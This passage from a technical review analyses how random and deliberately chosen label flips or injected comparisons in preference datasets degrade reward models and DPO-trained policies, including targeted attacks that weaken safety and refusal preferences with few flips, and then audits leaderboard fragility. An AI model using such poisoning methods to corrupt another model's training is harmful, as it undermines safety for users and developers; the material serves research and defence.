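DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%. It fell to chance level at 50%, where the labels carry no information. Individual rankings changed more than average accuracy did. The model trained with 10% flips ranked 11% of test comparisons differently from the model trained without flips, and the one trained with 30% flips ranked 20% differently. Many of these changes corrected wrong answers, which offset much of the effect of new errors on the average. Some may also be ordinary variation between training runs.

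Noise also increased the models' reliance on length. The correlation between a response's reward and its length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.22 at 10% flips and 0.29 at 30%. At 50% it fell to 0.15, but the rank correlation, which ignores the size of the scores, reached 0.39. The rise from 0.16 to 0.39 that the study highlights therefore combines two different measures. The increase up to 30% fits the calculation above if the two responses differ in length in most comparisons and the labels still determine the weight of length but no longer those of rarer features. At 50% the labels no longer favour any feature, so the tendency to rank by length must come from something else, such as the pretrained network.

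Statistical tests comparing five noisy models with five clean ones detected the damage at every flip rate, including 10%. Developers who have only the noisy dataset cannot make this comparison.

### Damage to the policy

A reward model with a small margin may still rank most pairs correctly, but a policy can depend on finer distinctions. Wu tested this without reinforcement learning. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 responses, and Wu selected the one that a noisy reward model scored highest. The reward model trained on clean labels then scored the selected response. Selecting from 64 responses raised the clean model's score by 0.335 when the selection also used clean labels, and by almost nothing when 50% of the labels were flipped. Every noisy model's own scores rose as the number of responses increased, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen steady progress.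 The clean model also scored its own selections, which inflates the result for clean labels.

Answer quality declines more steadily when a policy is trained directly on noisy labels. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model by ordinary DPO on 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons. A separate reward model compared its answers with those of a policy trained on the original labels.

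| Labels flipped at random | Win rate against DPO on the original labels |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% |
| 10% | 45.9% |
| 20% | 41.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% |

Shen and colleagues found that reward models trained on UltraFeedback kept at least 93% of their accuracy when 30% of the labels were flipped. The two studies used different models and training methods, so their figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a noise level with little effect on pairwise accuracy can still clearly degrade a policy.

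### Differences between datasets and features

In a rough comparison of two datasets, the one that seemed more redundant tolerated random label flips less well, which is the opposite of what we would expect if redundancy protects against them. Shen and colleagues measured how much of each dataset a model needs to reach 95% of the accuracy it gets from the full dataset. Models needed 10–25% of HH-RLHF, depending on the model, but at least half of PKU-SafeRLHF, which suggests that PKU-SafeRLHF is much less redundant. With 30% of the labels flipped, Llama2-7B kept 79% of its accuracy when trained on HH-RLHF, 85% on PKU-SafeRLHF and 93% on UltraFeedback.

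Close pairs could explain why HH-RLHF did worst. Using text embeddings, Shen and colleagues found that it has many more pairs of similar responses than UltraFeedback. They also suspected that its labels were noisier from the start, which would have the same effect, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. The difference between the datasets almost vanished with the chat version of Llama2-7B, which kept 93% on HH-RLHF and 94% on UltraFeedback. Its developers had already trained it on part of HH-RLHF, so it may have learned many of the preferences before training on the noisy labels.

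Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, studied the role of geometry more directly. In their theory, every comparison offers the same two one-word responses, and the prompts form two groups that call for opposite answers. Two quantities describe the geometry: the angle between the average embeddings of the groups, and a concentration γ that measures how tightly each group clusters around its average. They prove that if the groups are far enough apart, the error of a briefly trained model stays close to zero as long as the flip rate is below

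1/2 − C · ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N)

where N is the number of comparisons and C a constant. With loose clusters or little separation, N has to grow at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), up to logarithmic factors. Raising the flip rate from 10% to 40% then takes 16 times as many comparisons, and halving γ takes four times as many. The result covers DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC.

In simulations with 512 features, accuracy fell more slowly when the clusters were tighter or the dataset larger, as the theory predicted. Im and Li then trained all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B on statements about two behaviours, raising the flip rate from 0% to 50% in steps of five points. The average embeddings of the two groups were 18.3 units apart for willingness to make "acausal trades" (deals between agents that never communicate) and 5.1 for desire to remove safety precautions. Accuracy on the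 second behaviour began to fall steadily at a lower flip rate. On both behaviours, a smaller model separated the groups less well and was less robust.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to varying the geometry while measuring the effect of noise. But each dataset concerns only one behaviour, so the experiments test separation and total size, not the uneven coverage that makes the ten refusal comparisons fragile.

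Results by benchmark category offer indirect evidence. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2, where annotators rate each comparison on a seven-point scale from −3 to +3. They replaced between 25% and 100% of the ratings with random ones. A random rating has the opposite sign to a clear preference three times in seven, so replacing 50% of the ratings reverses only about 21% of clear preferences.

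| Ratings replaced | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.941 | 0.728 | 0.897 | 0.804 | 0.843 |
| 25% | 0.930 | 0.678 | 0.885 | 0.722 | 0.804 |
| 50% | 0.894 | 0.636 | 0.878 | 0.619 | 0.757 |
| 75% | 0.872 | 0.548 | 0.743 | 0.724 | 0.722 |
| 100% | 0.542 | 0.441 | 0.480 | 0.668 | 0.532 |

At 50% noise, accuracy fell by two points on safety, nine on the difficult chat comparisons and 19 on reasoning. Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that preferences about safety give a clearer signal. The reasoning scores are too erratic to support fine distinctions, since they rose between 50% and 75% noise and were still 0.668 when every rating was random. The categories describe the test questions, so they do not show how many training comparisons were relevant to each skill.

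A second test moved ratings up or down by one level. Even with every rating moved, the benchmark average was 0.846. A one-level shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but cannot reverse it, so the test mainly shows that errors in a preference's strength do far less harm than errors in its direction.

### How noisy public datasets are

The experiments flip labels in datasets that already contain labeling errors, and estimates of this existing noise vary widely. Pan and colleagues estimated it with Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels that are unlikely under a trained classifier's predictions. *PLC-DPO* (2026) counted how often the labels differed from an independent reward model's preferences on 8,000 UltraFeedback comparisons.

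| Dataset | Estimated noise | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 1% | Cleanlab, Pan and colleagues |
| HelpSteer | 4% | Cleanlab, Pan and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback | 6% | Cleanlab, Pan and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback | 23% | Disagreement with a reward model, *PLC-DPO* |
| HH-RLHF | 10–15% | Agreement between researchers and annotators, Wu |
| HH-RLHF | 25–30% | Earlier work cited by Im and Li |
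| HH-RLHF | 39% | Cleanlab, Pan and colleagues |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 48% | Cleanlab, Pan and colleagues |

The two highest figures probably overstate the share of wrong comparisons. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 examples in HH-RLHF, exactly twice its number of training comparisons, so they apparently gave each response its own label. A good response that lost to a better one would then count as bad, and Cleanlab could flag it even though the comparison was labelled correctly.

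Wu's error rate of 10–15% looks too low. It is based on a 63% agreement rate between the researchers who built HH-RLHF and their annotators. If both sides err independently and equally often, that agreement implies an error rate of about 25%. The annotators in the choice-blindness experiment agreed with the existing labels only 56% of the time. However, people can reasonably prefer different answers, so not all disagreement is error.

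### Errors that depend on the comparison

Real labeling errors are unlikely to be spread evenly across comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model implies more errors when the two responses are similar in quality, and Shen and colleagues cite earlier evidence that annotators agree less often on such pairs. Language-model judges may have a related weakness. Wu falsely told 15 judges that they had preferred the other response. Six of them accepted this claim in 4% to 33% of trials, and acceptance was more common when the judge's original choice had contradicted the human label.

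Errors on close calls are also the hardest to find. Luo and colleagues prove that even someone who knows the true scores cannot reliably tell from one label whether it has been flipped. If flipped and correct labels are equally likely beforehand, the best possible test is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|t|), where t is the score gap. This error rate is 18% at a gap of 1.5 and 50% at a gap of zero. A noise estimate based on one label per comparison must therefore rely on assumptions about the close calls.

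The evidence on how much such errors matter is mixed. Wu flipped the 30% of comparisons with the smallest margins and, separately, the 30% with the largest. The small-margin flips nearly destroyed the reward signal in both models, while the large-margin flips left most of it intact. DeBERTa's rankings differed from the clean model's on 40% of test comparisons after the small-margin flips and 23% after the large-margin flips. In the robot experiments, a few errors on close comparisons also did serious damage.

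A linear model predicts the opposite. Labels on close calls are split almost evenly, so reversing all of them should change little, while reversing the labels on clear cases should turn the strongest evidence into evidence for the opposite preference. The experimental result may depend on how these networks learn from one pass through HH-RLHF, and it needs to be repeated on other data before anyone relies on it.

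Errors tied to a feature fit the linear theory better, because they all push in the same direction. In linear simulations with flip rates from 10% to 40%, Luo and colleagues found that DPO's weight vector was off by an average of 22° when flips were random and 34° when they depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. With correct labels, the error was about 9° in both designs. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared random flips with flips that depended on response length, in a 2.8-billion-parameter language model trained on Anthropic's dialogue data. Once the length-dependent flips reached 20%, a method designed for noisy labels did worse than ordinary DPO.

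*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore estimates a separate flip probability for each comparison from the lengths of the responses and the reward margin. This can represent a bias towards long answers, but only if the chosen features capture the real cause of the errors. Some causes are hard to anticipate. Wu recalls a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that people found only by manual inspection, months after the release. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

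### From random noise to chosen flips

If a model fails when 30% of its labels are flipped at random, an attacker who can flip 30% of the labels could also make it fail by choosing the same ones. A model that passes this test may still fail when an attacker flips far fewer labels. In the formatting and refusal dataset, about 3,000 random flips reverse the weight on refusal with 12% probability, while four chosen flips reverse it every time. Even the weight on formatting would reverse under 2,998 chosen flips, although the same number of random flips leaves its sign unchanged.

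Im and Li expect their error bound to worsen when an adversary chooses which labels are wrong. They expect the size of the change to depend on the variance and geometry of the data, but they do not derive the new bound. Studies of deliberate attacks often measure the difference directly by including random label flips as a control.

A developer could still use random noise to find the weak directions by retraining on many random draws of flipped labels and recording how much each preference varies between draws. In a linear model, the preferences tested by the fewest comparisons vary most, and a few chosen flips can also reverse them. Wu tracked how reward correlated with 13 surface features, including length, punctuation and list items, but such features are a poor measure of a preference as specific as refusing a dangerous request.

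## Experiments with labels flipped on purpose

Flipping deliberately selected labels can do serious damage at rates where random flips have no visible effect. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this difference on reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, trained on about 102,000 safety-related comparisons. They wanted to make the models worse at recognising safe answers without making them worse at judging ordinary chat. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher.

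Besides flipping labels at random, the team ranked response pairs for flipping by the gap between the reward model's scores for the two responses, or by how much the responses differed on 32 safety-related features. They found these features with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Movva and colleagues used to describe preference datasets.

| Model and choice of flips | Safety, 0.5% flipped | Safety, 5% flipped | Chat, 0.5% flipped | Chat, 5% flipped |
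|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, random | 93.2 | 92.8 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| 1B, by score gap | 89.9 | 77.7 | 88.8 | 57.5 |
| 1B, by safety features | 83.1 | 71.8 | 89.1 | 91.3 |
| 3B, random | 94.7 | 93.9 | 90.2 | 84.6 |
| 3B, by score gap | 93.2 | 81.1 | 86.6 | 54.5 |
| 3B, by safety features | 86.9 | 75.1 | 90.8 | 90.5 |

Without any flips, the smaller model scored 92.3% on safety and 89.4% on chat, and the larger one scored 94.9% and 89.1%. Flipping about 510 labels chosen by safety features more than doubled the smaller model's safety error rate, from 7.7% to 16.9%, while flipping ten times as many labels at random left that rate unchanged. The targeted flips did not substantially reduce chat accuracy, as the linear theory would predict. If the flipped difference vectors lie mostly along the safety features, their sum moves the model along those features and very little in other directions.

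Flips chosen by score gap had no such focus. Flipping 5% of the labels this way lowered chat accuracy to nearly 50%, the level expected from guessing. The flipped comparisons were probably those with the widest gaps, which are the clearest examples of whatever the reward model has learned. If so, the result agrees with the linear model, where reversing clear cases does the most harm, but disagrees with Wu's experiment on HH-RLHF, where flipping large-margin comparisons left most of the reward signal intact.

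Knowing the right direction mattered most when few labels were flipped. Shi and colleagues repeated the attack on the smaller model with a sparse autoencoder that they had not fine-tuned on safety data. At a flip rate of 0.5%, this version lowered safety accuracy only to 91.1, while the fine-tuned version lowered it to 83.1. At 5%, the results were close, at 73.8 and 71.8 respectively.

*SAFER* and *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (2024) both concern label flips alone. The latter studies attackers who open fake accounts or take over real ones to mislabel comparisons for a Bradley–Terry reward model. Other studies let the attacker write text. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), the attacker adds whole comparisons to Stanford Human Preferences, which has about 349,000 training comparisons. The injected responses mention a chosen entity, and the researchers test the reward model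 on held-out comparisons, both clean and injected. Few ordinary comparisons are likely to depend on whether a response names that entity, so the injected ones add a direction that the clean data barely cover. An annotator who can only flip labels would have almost no comparisons to flip along that direction.

*PoisonBench* (Fu et al., 2025) compared how susceptible different language models are to poisoned preference data. Larger models were not always more resistant, and an attack built on certain trigger phrases could also be activated by triggers absent from the poisoned data. Planting a trigger means editing text, so these results do not isolate the effect of labels. The paper also reports a log-linear relationship between the share of poisoned data and the effect of the attack, which usually means that each doubling of the share adds a similar amount to the effect. The targeted flips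 in *SAFER* followed a roughly similar pattern. Raising the flip rate tenfold, from 0.5% to 5%, only about doubled the smaller model's loss of safety accuracy, from 9 points to 21.

### Label changes that cancel

In a linear model, the effect of a set of flips depends only on the sum of their difference vectors, so quite different sets can have the same effect. Kusaka and colleagues built their attack theory on this. Let x be the features of a comparison's first response minus those of the second, and let y be 1 if the label favours the first response and 0 if it favours the second. The fitted reward weights r then satisfy

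x₁(y₁ − σ(r·x₁)) + … + x_N(y_N − σ(r·x_N)) = 0

The labels enter this equation only through the sum y₁x₁ + … + y_N x_N, so two labellings with the same sum produce the same reward, no matter how many labels they disagree on.

Suppose an attacker reverses one label that favoured a response with headings and another that favoured a refusal. The two flips shift the sum by one unit of formatting and one unit of refusal. If the dataset also contains a comparison whose preferred response had both headings and a refusal, reversing that single label produces the same reward. Flips can also cancel. If an attacker reverses one label in favour of a longer answer and another in favour of an answer shorter by the same amount, the pair has no net effect on length, so neither flip is needed.

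The sum has n components, one for each feature, and the dataset has N labels. If the difference vectors span the feature space, there are N − n independent ways to change the labels without changing the reward. If N is smaller than n and the vectors are linearly independent, every label change changes the reward.

Kusaka and colleagues prove that finding the smallest total change to the labels that has a given effect is a convex optimisation problem. This is far easier than finding the exact smallest set of flips, which is NP-hard. It is easier because they let the attacker change a label by a fraction, as if many people had labelled each comparison and the attacker could alter the share who preferred each response. With one label per comparison, the fractions have to be rounded to 0 or 1, and the reward is then only approximately the same. Rounding does less harm in large datasets, because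 an optimal solution needs at most n fractional labels however large N is.

### When the savings begin

The team first tested the theory on synthetic comparisons with random features. One attack flipped 10% of the labels at random, and another flipped 10% chosen to raise the reward for a single feature. For each attack, the team looked for a smaller set of flips with the same intended effect, and found one once there were about five times as many comparisons as features. With a single label per comparison and a large enough dataset, rounding to whole flips changed the predicted preferences by about a tenth as much as the attack did.

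A rough calculation explains the threshold for random flips. Write the label changes as a list of N numbers, one per comparison, and remove the part that does not affect the reward. If the attacker reverses a share p of the labels and the difference vectors are random, what remains is a small fractional change to nearly every label. The absolute values of these changes add up to about

√(2pnN/π)

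The original attack flips pN labels. The remaining part is the same size when N = 2n/(πp), which is 6.4 comparisons per feature at p = 10%. At p = 5% the threshold rises to about 13, so attacks that reverse fewer labels need more comparisons per feature before a substitute requires fewer flips. The remaining part is not always a valid labelling, because it can push a label outside the range from 0 to 1. In the synthetic tests, however, its size was a good upper estimate of the smallest attack's size whenever it was below that of the original attack.

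### Savings on real datasets

For their tests on real data, Kusaka and colleagues started with an existing attack that reverses 5% of the labels to make a language model write longer answers. They used the model's features from before training to compute substitute attacks that reverse fewer labels. They then trained all of the model's parameters with DPO, separately on the original labels, the attacked labels and the substitute labels. They measured an attack's success by how much longer the answers were, on average, than those of the model trained on the original labels.

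| Dataset and model | Comparisons per feature | Flips saved | Added length, original attack | Added length, cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13B | 14 | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7B | 18 | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13B | 31 | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7B | 39 | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
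| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |

The savings rise with the number of comparisons per feature in every row. The lowest ratio, 14, is just above the rough threshold of 13 and has the smallest saving. On the small social-reasoning dataset, which has fewer training comparisons than features, the method saved nothing. The pattern also matches another of the paper's theorems, which shows that a richer set of features can raise but never lower the number of label changes needed to reach the same reward, because fewer label changes cancel out when there are more features.

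The evidence that attacks with fewer flips kept their effect is weaker. On PKU-SafeRLHF they roughly did, and for Llama-2-13B the effect grew, which the theory does not predict. On HH-RLHF the effect shrank for all three models. For the two Llama models, runs of the original attack varied so much that the decline may be due to chance. For Phi-3.5-mini the runs agreed closely, and the attack with 30% fewer flips added only half as much length. Kusaka and colleagues compare each substitute with the full 5% attack, not with a smaller version of it. Simply flipping 30% fewer labels in the original attack might have kept as much of the effect, especially if damage grows only with the logarithm of the number of flips.

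The reduction in flips is also relative to one attack that was not designed to minimize them. On HH-RLHF, a 30% reduction lowers the number of flips from about 8,040 to 5,600, but a different attack might produce longer answers with even fewer.

### Planted flips on Stanford Human Preferences

Yang and colleagues tested whether an attacker who knows the target policy can work out which labels to flip. They used a small frozen language model to convert 20,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences into difference vectors of 768 features, and trained a log-linear policy on them. They picked a few labels at random and defined the target as the result of flipping exactly those labels, so a successful attack existed in every trial. They then used search methods to look for those labels.

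A lattice-based method, which searches for the smallest set of flips, worked on samples of 50 comparisons with seven planted flips. A greedy method worked on samples of 401 comparisons with ten planted flips and a budget of 15. In one case with 50 comparisons where both methods found all seven planted flips, the lattice search took 0.69 seconds and the greedy search took about 0.0001 seconds.

The greedy method did clearly better when coherence was lower. On the sample selected for low coherence (0.26), it found more of the planted flips and often came very close to the target after ten choices. On the random sample, with a coherence of 0.81, it chose more wrong comparisons, and some later choices moved it further from the target. The theoretical guarantee covers only two flips at the lower coherence and one at the higher.

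This is consistent with the certificates, under which low coherence limits how far a given number of flips can push the model. The planted flips are chosen so that they can reach the target, so the experiment tests only how easily an attacker can identify the right flips. An attacker with a target far from the current model would still prefer the sample with high coherence, where flipping a neighbour of the best comparison moves the model nearly as far as flipping the best comparison itself.

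The team also retrained policies to check that the flips had the intended effect. Policies trained on the recovered flips ended about 0.012 from those trained on the planted flips. In the case where both methods found all seven flips, reversing those labels, 14% of a small dataset, moved the policy about 0.224 from the one trained on clean labels, roughly 19 times as far.

The first figure is harder to interpret. When a method recovers every planted flip, the recovered and planted datasets are identical, so 0.012 and 0.224 are not a matched pair. The distance to the planted policy also barely changed at settings where the lattice search missed most of the planted flips. Yang and colleagues explain that different sets of flips can produce similar policies when the training set is small. The exact substitutes that Kusaka and colleagues describe probably do not exist among 50 comparisons with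 768 features. The similarity may instead come from nearly parallel difference vectors, or from training that stops before the policies diverge. A small distance is therefore weak evidence that the search found the right labels.

### Whether redundancy protects

More comparisons on a direction raise the number of flips needed to reverse it, but they also give the attacker more labels to choose from. Which effect is larger depends on what the extra comparisons look like.

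In the earlier examples, a preference rested on ten comparisons, each with a difference of one unit. Eight favoured the feature, and reversing the preference took four flips. Ten more comparisons with the same split would raise that to seven flips. Suppose the developer instead adds one correctly labelled comparison that favours the feature, with a difference of five units. The favourable labels then have a total weight of 13 and the unfavourable ones a total of 2. Flipping the new label changes the totals to 8 and 7, and flipping one more favourable label makes them 7 and 8. Adding this correct comparison therefore reduces the number of flips an attacker needs from four to two.

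The same applies with many features. If the new comparisons resemble the old ones, the evidence against the attacker's target grows at the same rate as the supply of useful flips, so the number of flips needed grows in proportion to the dataset. Choosing flips carefully lowers the fraction needed but cannot stop this growth, because each flip can cancel only a limited amount of the evidence. In the synthetic tests of Kusaka and colleagues, chosen flips reproduced the effect of random flips with fewer changes, and this reduction kept growing with the dataset, but random flips mostly cancel one another and leave little effect to reproduce. For the targeted attack on real datasets, choosing flips reduced the number needed by about 30% at most, while doubling a dataset with similar comparisons would double that number. On this evidence, redundancy protects against an attacker who can flip only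 a fixed number of labels, provided that the added comparisons bear on the preference at risk and no small group of them has much longer difference vectors than the rest.

Collecting more comparisons gives much less protection when an attacker controls a fixed fraction of the labels. The number of labels the attacker can flip then grows with the dataset, and the extra comparisons only make it easier to find effective ones to flip. A company that sends 5% of its labelling to a compromised contractor would gain little from ordering more labels if the contractor kept the same share.

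### Comparisons added from outside

An attacker who injects comparisons can add ones unlike any in the dataset. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* assumes that the attacker knows everything about the training and can construct a pair of responses with any difference vector. In its theorems on reward models, the attacker injects identical copies of one comparison, which is the extreme case of near-duplication.

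The number of copies follows from a limit on what each one can contribute. Suppose the attacker wants the reward weights ω†, under which the injected comparison has a score gap of t in favour of its label. The comparison then pushes the model with strength tσ(−t), measured along ω†. If the gap is small, the difference vector has little length in that direction. If it is large, the target model already agrees with the label and the push fades. The product peaks at about 0.28, when the gap is 1.28. With g† as the gradient of the clean loss at the target, including any penalty on the weights, the attacker needs

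(ω†·g†) / 0.28

comparisons, rounded up, whenever ω†·g† is positive.

Flipping an existing label can have a much larger effect than injecting a new comparison. A flip removes a correct label as well as adding a wrong one, so it contributes the full score gap that the target assigns to that comparison. At a gap of 1.28, one flip has the same effect as 4.6 injected comparisons.

The clean gradient is a sum over the existing comparisons, so if they oppose the target, the number of injected comparisons needed grows in proportion to the number of existing ones. But suppose the target only adds a weight of 2 on a feature that no existing comparison tests, and training includes a penalty of half the squared length of the weights. Then only the penalty opposes the target, ω†·g† is 4, and 15 injected comparisons are enough whether the clean dataset has a thousand comparisons or a million. Flipping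 labels could not reach this target, because it cannot move a weight along an untested direction. Injecting comparisons that mention a chosen entity probably comes close to this case.

The theorems give upper limits on the number of comparisons an attacker needs to add, and these limits grow in proportion to the size of the original dataset. Yang and colleagues describe this as showing that the number needed must itself grow in proportion, but the example of the untested feature shows that it can stay fixed. One of the limits also rises steeply when the covariance matrix Σ has a very small eigenvalue, meaning that some direction has poor coverage. The rise makes that limit less informative, but does not mean that poor coverage protects a model. Another limit in the same paper does not involve Σ.

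The paper's lower limit for DPO shrinks as the clean dataset grows. Ignoring rounding and the attacker's tolerance, it is

λ × (distance from the starting parameters to the target)² / 0.28 − N

where λ is the strength of a penalty for moving the parameters. With λ = 1 and a distance of 10, the attacker needs about 360 comparisons if there are no clean ones. Once the clean dataset has more than 360, the limit falls below zero and rules nothing out. The paper uses this limit to argue that DPO becomes harder to attack than RLHF as the target moves further from the starting model. The protection comes from the penalty on the parameters, however, and the usual DPO loss does not include one. At λ = 0 the limit disappears.

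### From small linear tests to large models

In a linear model, the ratio of comparisons to features determines how much freedom an attacker has, but it is unclear what to count as features when a language model trains all its layers. Kusaka and colleagues count only the outputs that feed the last layer, which gives HH-RLHF dozens of comparisons per feature. But the exact effect of a flip on a fully trained network is a gradient with one entry per parameter. If each parameter counts as a feature, HH-RLHF has thousands of times fewer comparisons than features, and exact substitutes would almost certainly not exist. If these gradients concentrate in a few thousand directions, the last-layer count may still be about right.

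The theory of trainable features leads to the opposite conclusion. Kusaka and colleagues show that in the worst case, the n conditions a substitute must meet reduce to one, which would let an attacker reach the target with very few flips. This requires the network to settle on features that distinguish responses only by the attacker's intended reward. They consider the result too conservative for practice, because many other solutions fit the same labels and training may end at one of those. In their experiments, which fall between these extremes, substitutes computed from the initial features still lengthened the answers, but sometimes by much less.

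The tests on Stanford Human Preferences cannot narrow this down. They use frozen features, and their largest sample has about half a comparison per feature, so they provide little evidence about datasets with plenty of substitutes. *SAFER* trains whole networks, and its targeted flips show that an attacker can find a vulnerable direction in them. But Shi and colleagues scored only the reward models, using a benchmark of fixed response pairs. That benchmark does not measure which responses a policy trained on those rewards would learn to produce, so it cannot show whether the policy would answer dangerous requests more often.

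## Audits: how few votes decide existing results

An auditor can measure the sensitivity of an existing dataset without planting false labels, by removing the few data points that most support a conclusion, refitting the model and checking whether the conclusion still holds. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) developed this method for economics. In one of its examples, a trial of small loans in Mexico with about 16,500 households, the estimated effect on business profit was −4.55 dollars per fortnight. Removing a single household changed the estimate to +0.40, and removing 15 made it +7.03 and statistically significant. Other researchers have since applied the method to chatbot leaderboards, which use the same Bradley–Terry model as reward training and take seconds to refit.

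### Finding the most influential votes

Testing every possible set of removals is as impractical as testing every set of flips. Broderick and colleagues give every data point a weight of 1 and calculate how fast the result changes as each weight falls. They then remove the points that, by this estimate, most support the conclusion, and refit. If the refit changes the conclusion, the conclusion is certainly fragile, even if the estimate used to select the points was rough.

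For a Bradley–Terry fit, let x be the difference vector of one vote, taken as winner minus loser, and let p be the probability that the fitted model gives to the recorded result. Let z be the difference vector of the two chatbots whose order is in question, so that z·θ is the gap between their scores. Removing the vote changes this gap by approximately

−(1 − p) × zᵀH⁻¹x

The factor 1 − p measures how surprising the vote is. The factor zᵀH⁻¹x is the vote's leverage, which measures how strongly it can move this gap given all the other votes. On a leaderboard, the curvature H is the graph Laplacian from the earlier section, with each vote weighted by p(1 − p). Fixing one chatbot's score at zero makes H invertible.

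Flipping the vote changes the gap by −zᵀH⁻¹x, without the surprise factor. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, describe a flip as a removal plus the addition of the reversed vote, which is why it moves the fit further than a removal alone. A flip has twice the effect of a removal for a toss-up, ten times the effect for a result to which the model gave a 90% probability, and only slightly more effect for an upset with a 5% probability.

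### When the approximation misses fragility

The formula fails on the ten refusal comparisons from the earlier examples. Eight labels favour refusing, and the fitted weight is 1.39. The formula predicts that removing a favourable label lowers the weight by 0.125, so the weight would stay positive even if all eight were removed. But refitting after seven removals gives a weight of −0.69, because one favourable label and two unfavourable ones remain. Each removal lowers the curvature and makes the remaining favourable labels more influential, while the formula uses values calculated from the full dataset.

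*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) found other failures of the approximation in ordinary linear regression. In one test, 1,000 points had a downward slope, and a single point very far away turned the fitted slope upward. The line passed so close to the distant point that its residual, and therefore its influence score, was almost zero, so the approximation chose a different point to remove. In another test, ten outliers masked one another, because removing any one of them left nine to hold the line in place. A slower method, which removes one point and refits before choosing the next, succeeded in all the paper's realistic tests.

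Votes on a leaderboard all have difference vectors of the same length, so none can be a distant outlier, but masking can still occur. Reward-model data can have both problems. Adding up individual scores ignores how data points interact, and masking is one result. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) used such scores to choose training images for small classifiers. The chosen sets did worse than random ones, and some lacked entire classes of image.

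### How few votes change the leader

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Jenny Huang, Yunyi Shen and colleagues audited nine datasets. Five contain votes from Chatbot Arena and related sites for images, web development and web search. Two come from MT-bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions designed to separate strong models from weak ones. Its human judges were 58 expert-level labellers, mostly graduate students. The other two contain basketball and tennis results. The table shows how many removals or flips changed the top-ranked model, team or player, and includes Oyarhoseini and colleagues' counts for seven of the datasets.

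| Dataset and judge | Votes or matches | Removals, Huang, Shen and colleagues | Removals, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Flips, Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) | 5 | 3 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 (0.015%) | 24 | 15 |
| Chatbot Arena, language model | 49,938 | 9 (0.018%) | 9 | 6 |
| Vision Arena, human | about 29,850 | 28 (0.094%) | 50 | 25 |
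| WebDev Arena, human | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) | 179 | 12 |
| Search Arena, human | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) | – | – |
| MT-bench, language model | 2,400 | 40 (1.67%) | – | – |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 (2.16%) | 6 | 3 |
| MT-bench, human | 3,355 | 92 (2.74%) | 92 | 46 |

Both teams refitted the model to confirm the changes. Their counts are upper limits on the number of removals needed, because neither search is certain to find the smallest set. On WebDev Arena, one team removed 179 votes and the other 18, probably because the first search failed to find a smaller set, though the teams may also have treated ties differently.

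Lower positions in Chatbot Arena were just as fragile. Removing 29 votes changed which models were in the top three, removing three changed the top five, and removing one changed the top ten or the top twenty. Rankings by language-model judges were not consistently more or less fragile than rankings by people.

### Why surprising votes weigh most

The two decisive votes on Chatbot Arena were losses by a leading GPT-4 model to Vicuna-13b and StripedHyena-Nous-7b, ranked 43rd and 45th. But one of the paper's appendices ranks Vicuna 22nd, and the main text and the appendices name different GPT-4 versions as the loser. The appendix that prints the answers names GPT-4-0125-preview. Removing losses raises a model's score, so this version must have been second before the two votes were removed and first afterwards.

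One user had asked how to package Python classes for installation, and the other wanted ideas for C++ projects to put on a CV. Vicuna's answer was cut off, and StripedHyena's list had little to do with C++. When Huang, Shen and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to compare the answers, it favoured GPT-4's both times. The votes may therefore be mistakes, but the audit did not select them for that reason. The Bradley–Terry fit doesn't use the text, so any other loss by the same model to the same opponent would have had the same influence.

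A top model almost always beats an opponent in 45th place, so a loss has a surprise factor close to 1, compared with about 0.5 for a vote between two equally good models. A head-to-head vote between the top two has more leverage because it affects both of their scores. But GPT-4-1106-preview had more votes than any other model, so a single vote hardly moved its score. Suppose the leader has four times as many votes as its rival and the other models' scores are well determined. Removing the rival's loss to the leader then closes the gap only about two thirds as much as removing a loss that had a 5% chance of happening.

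How surprising a vote is matters less when the vote has high leverage. The one vote that changed the top ten was between the models in tenth and eleventh place. In every Chatbot Arena ranking change that Huang, Shen and colleagues inspected, each removed vote involved at least one of the two models that swapped places. The geometry explains this pattern, because if every pair of models had equally many votes with equally close results, votes between two other models would have no first-order effect on the gap between the two that swapped.

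### Near-tie or geometry

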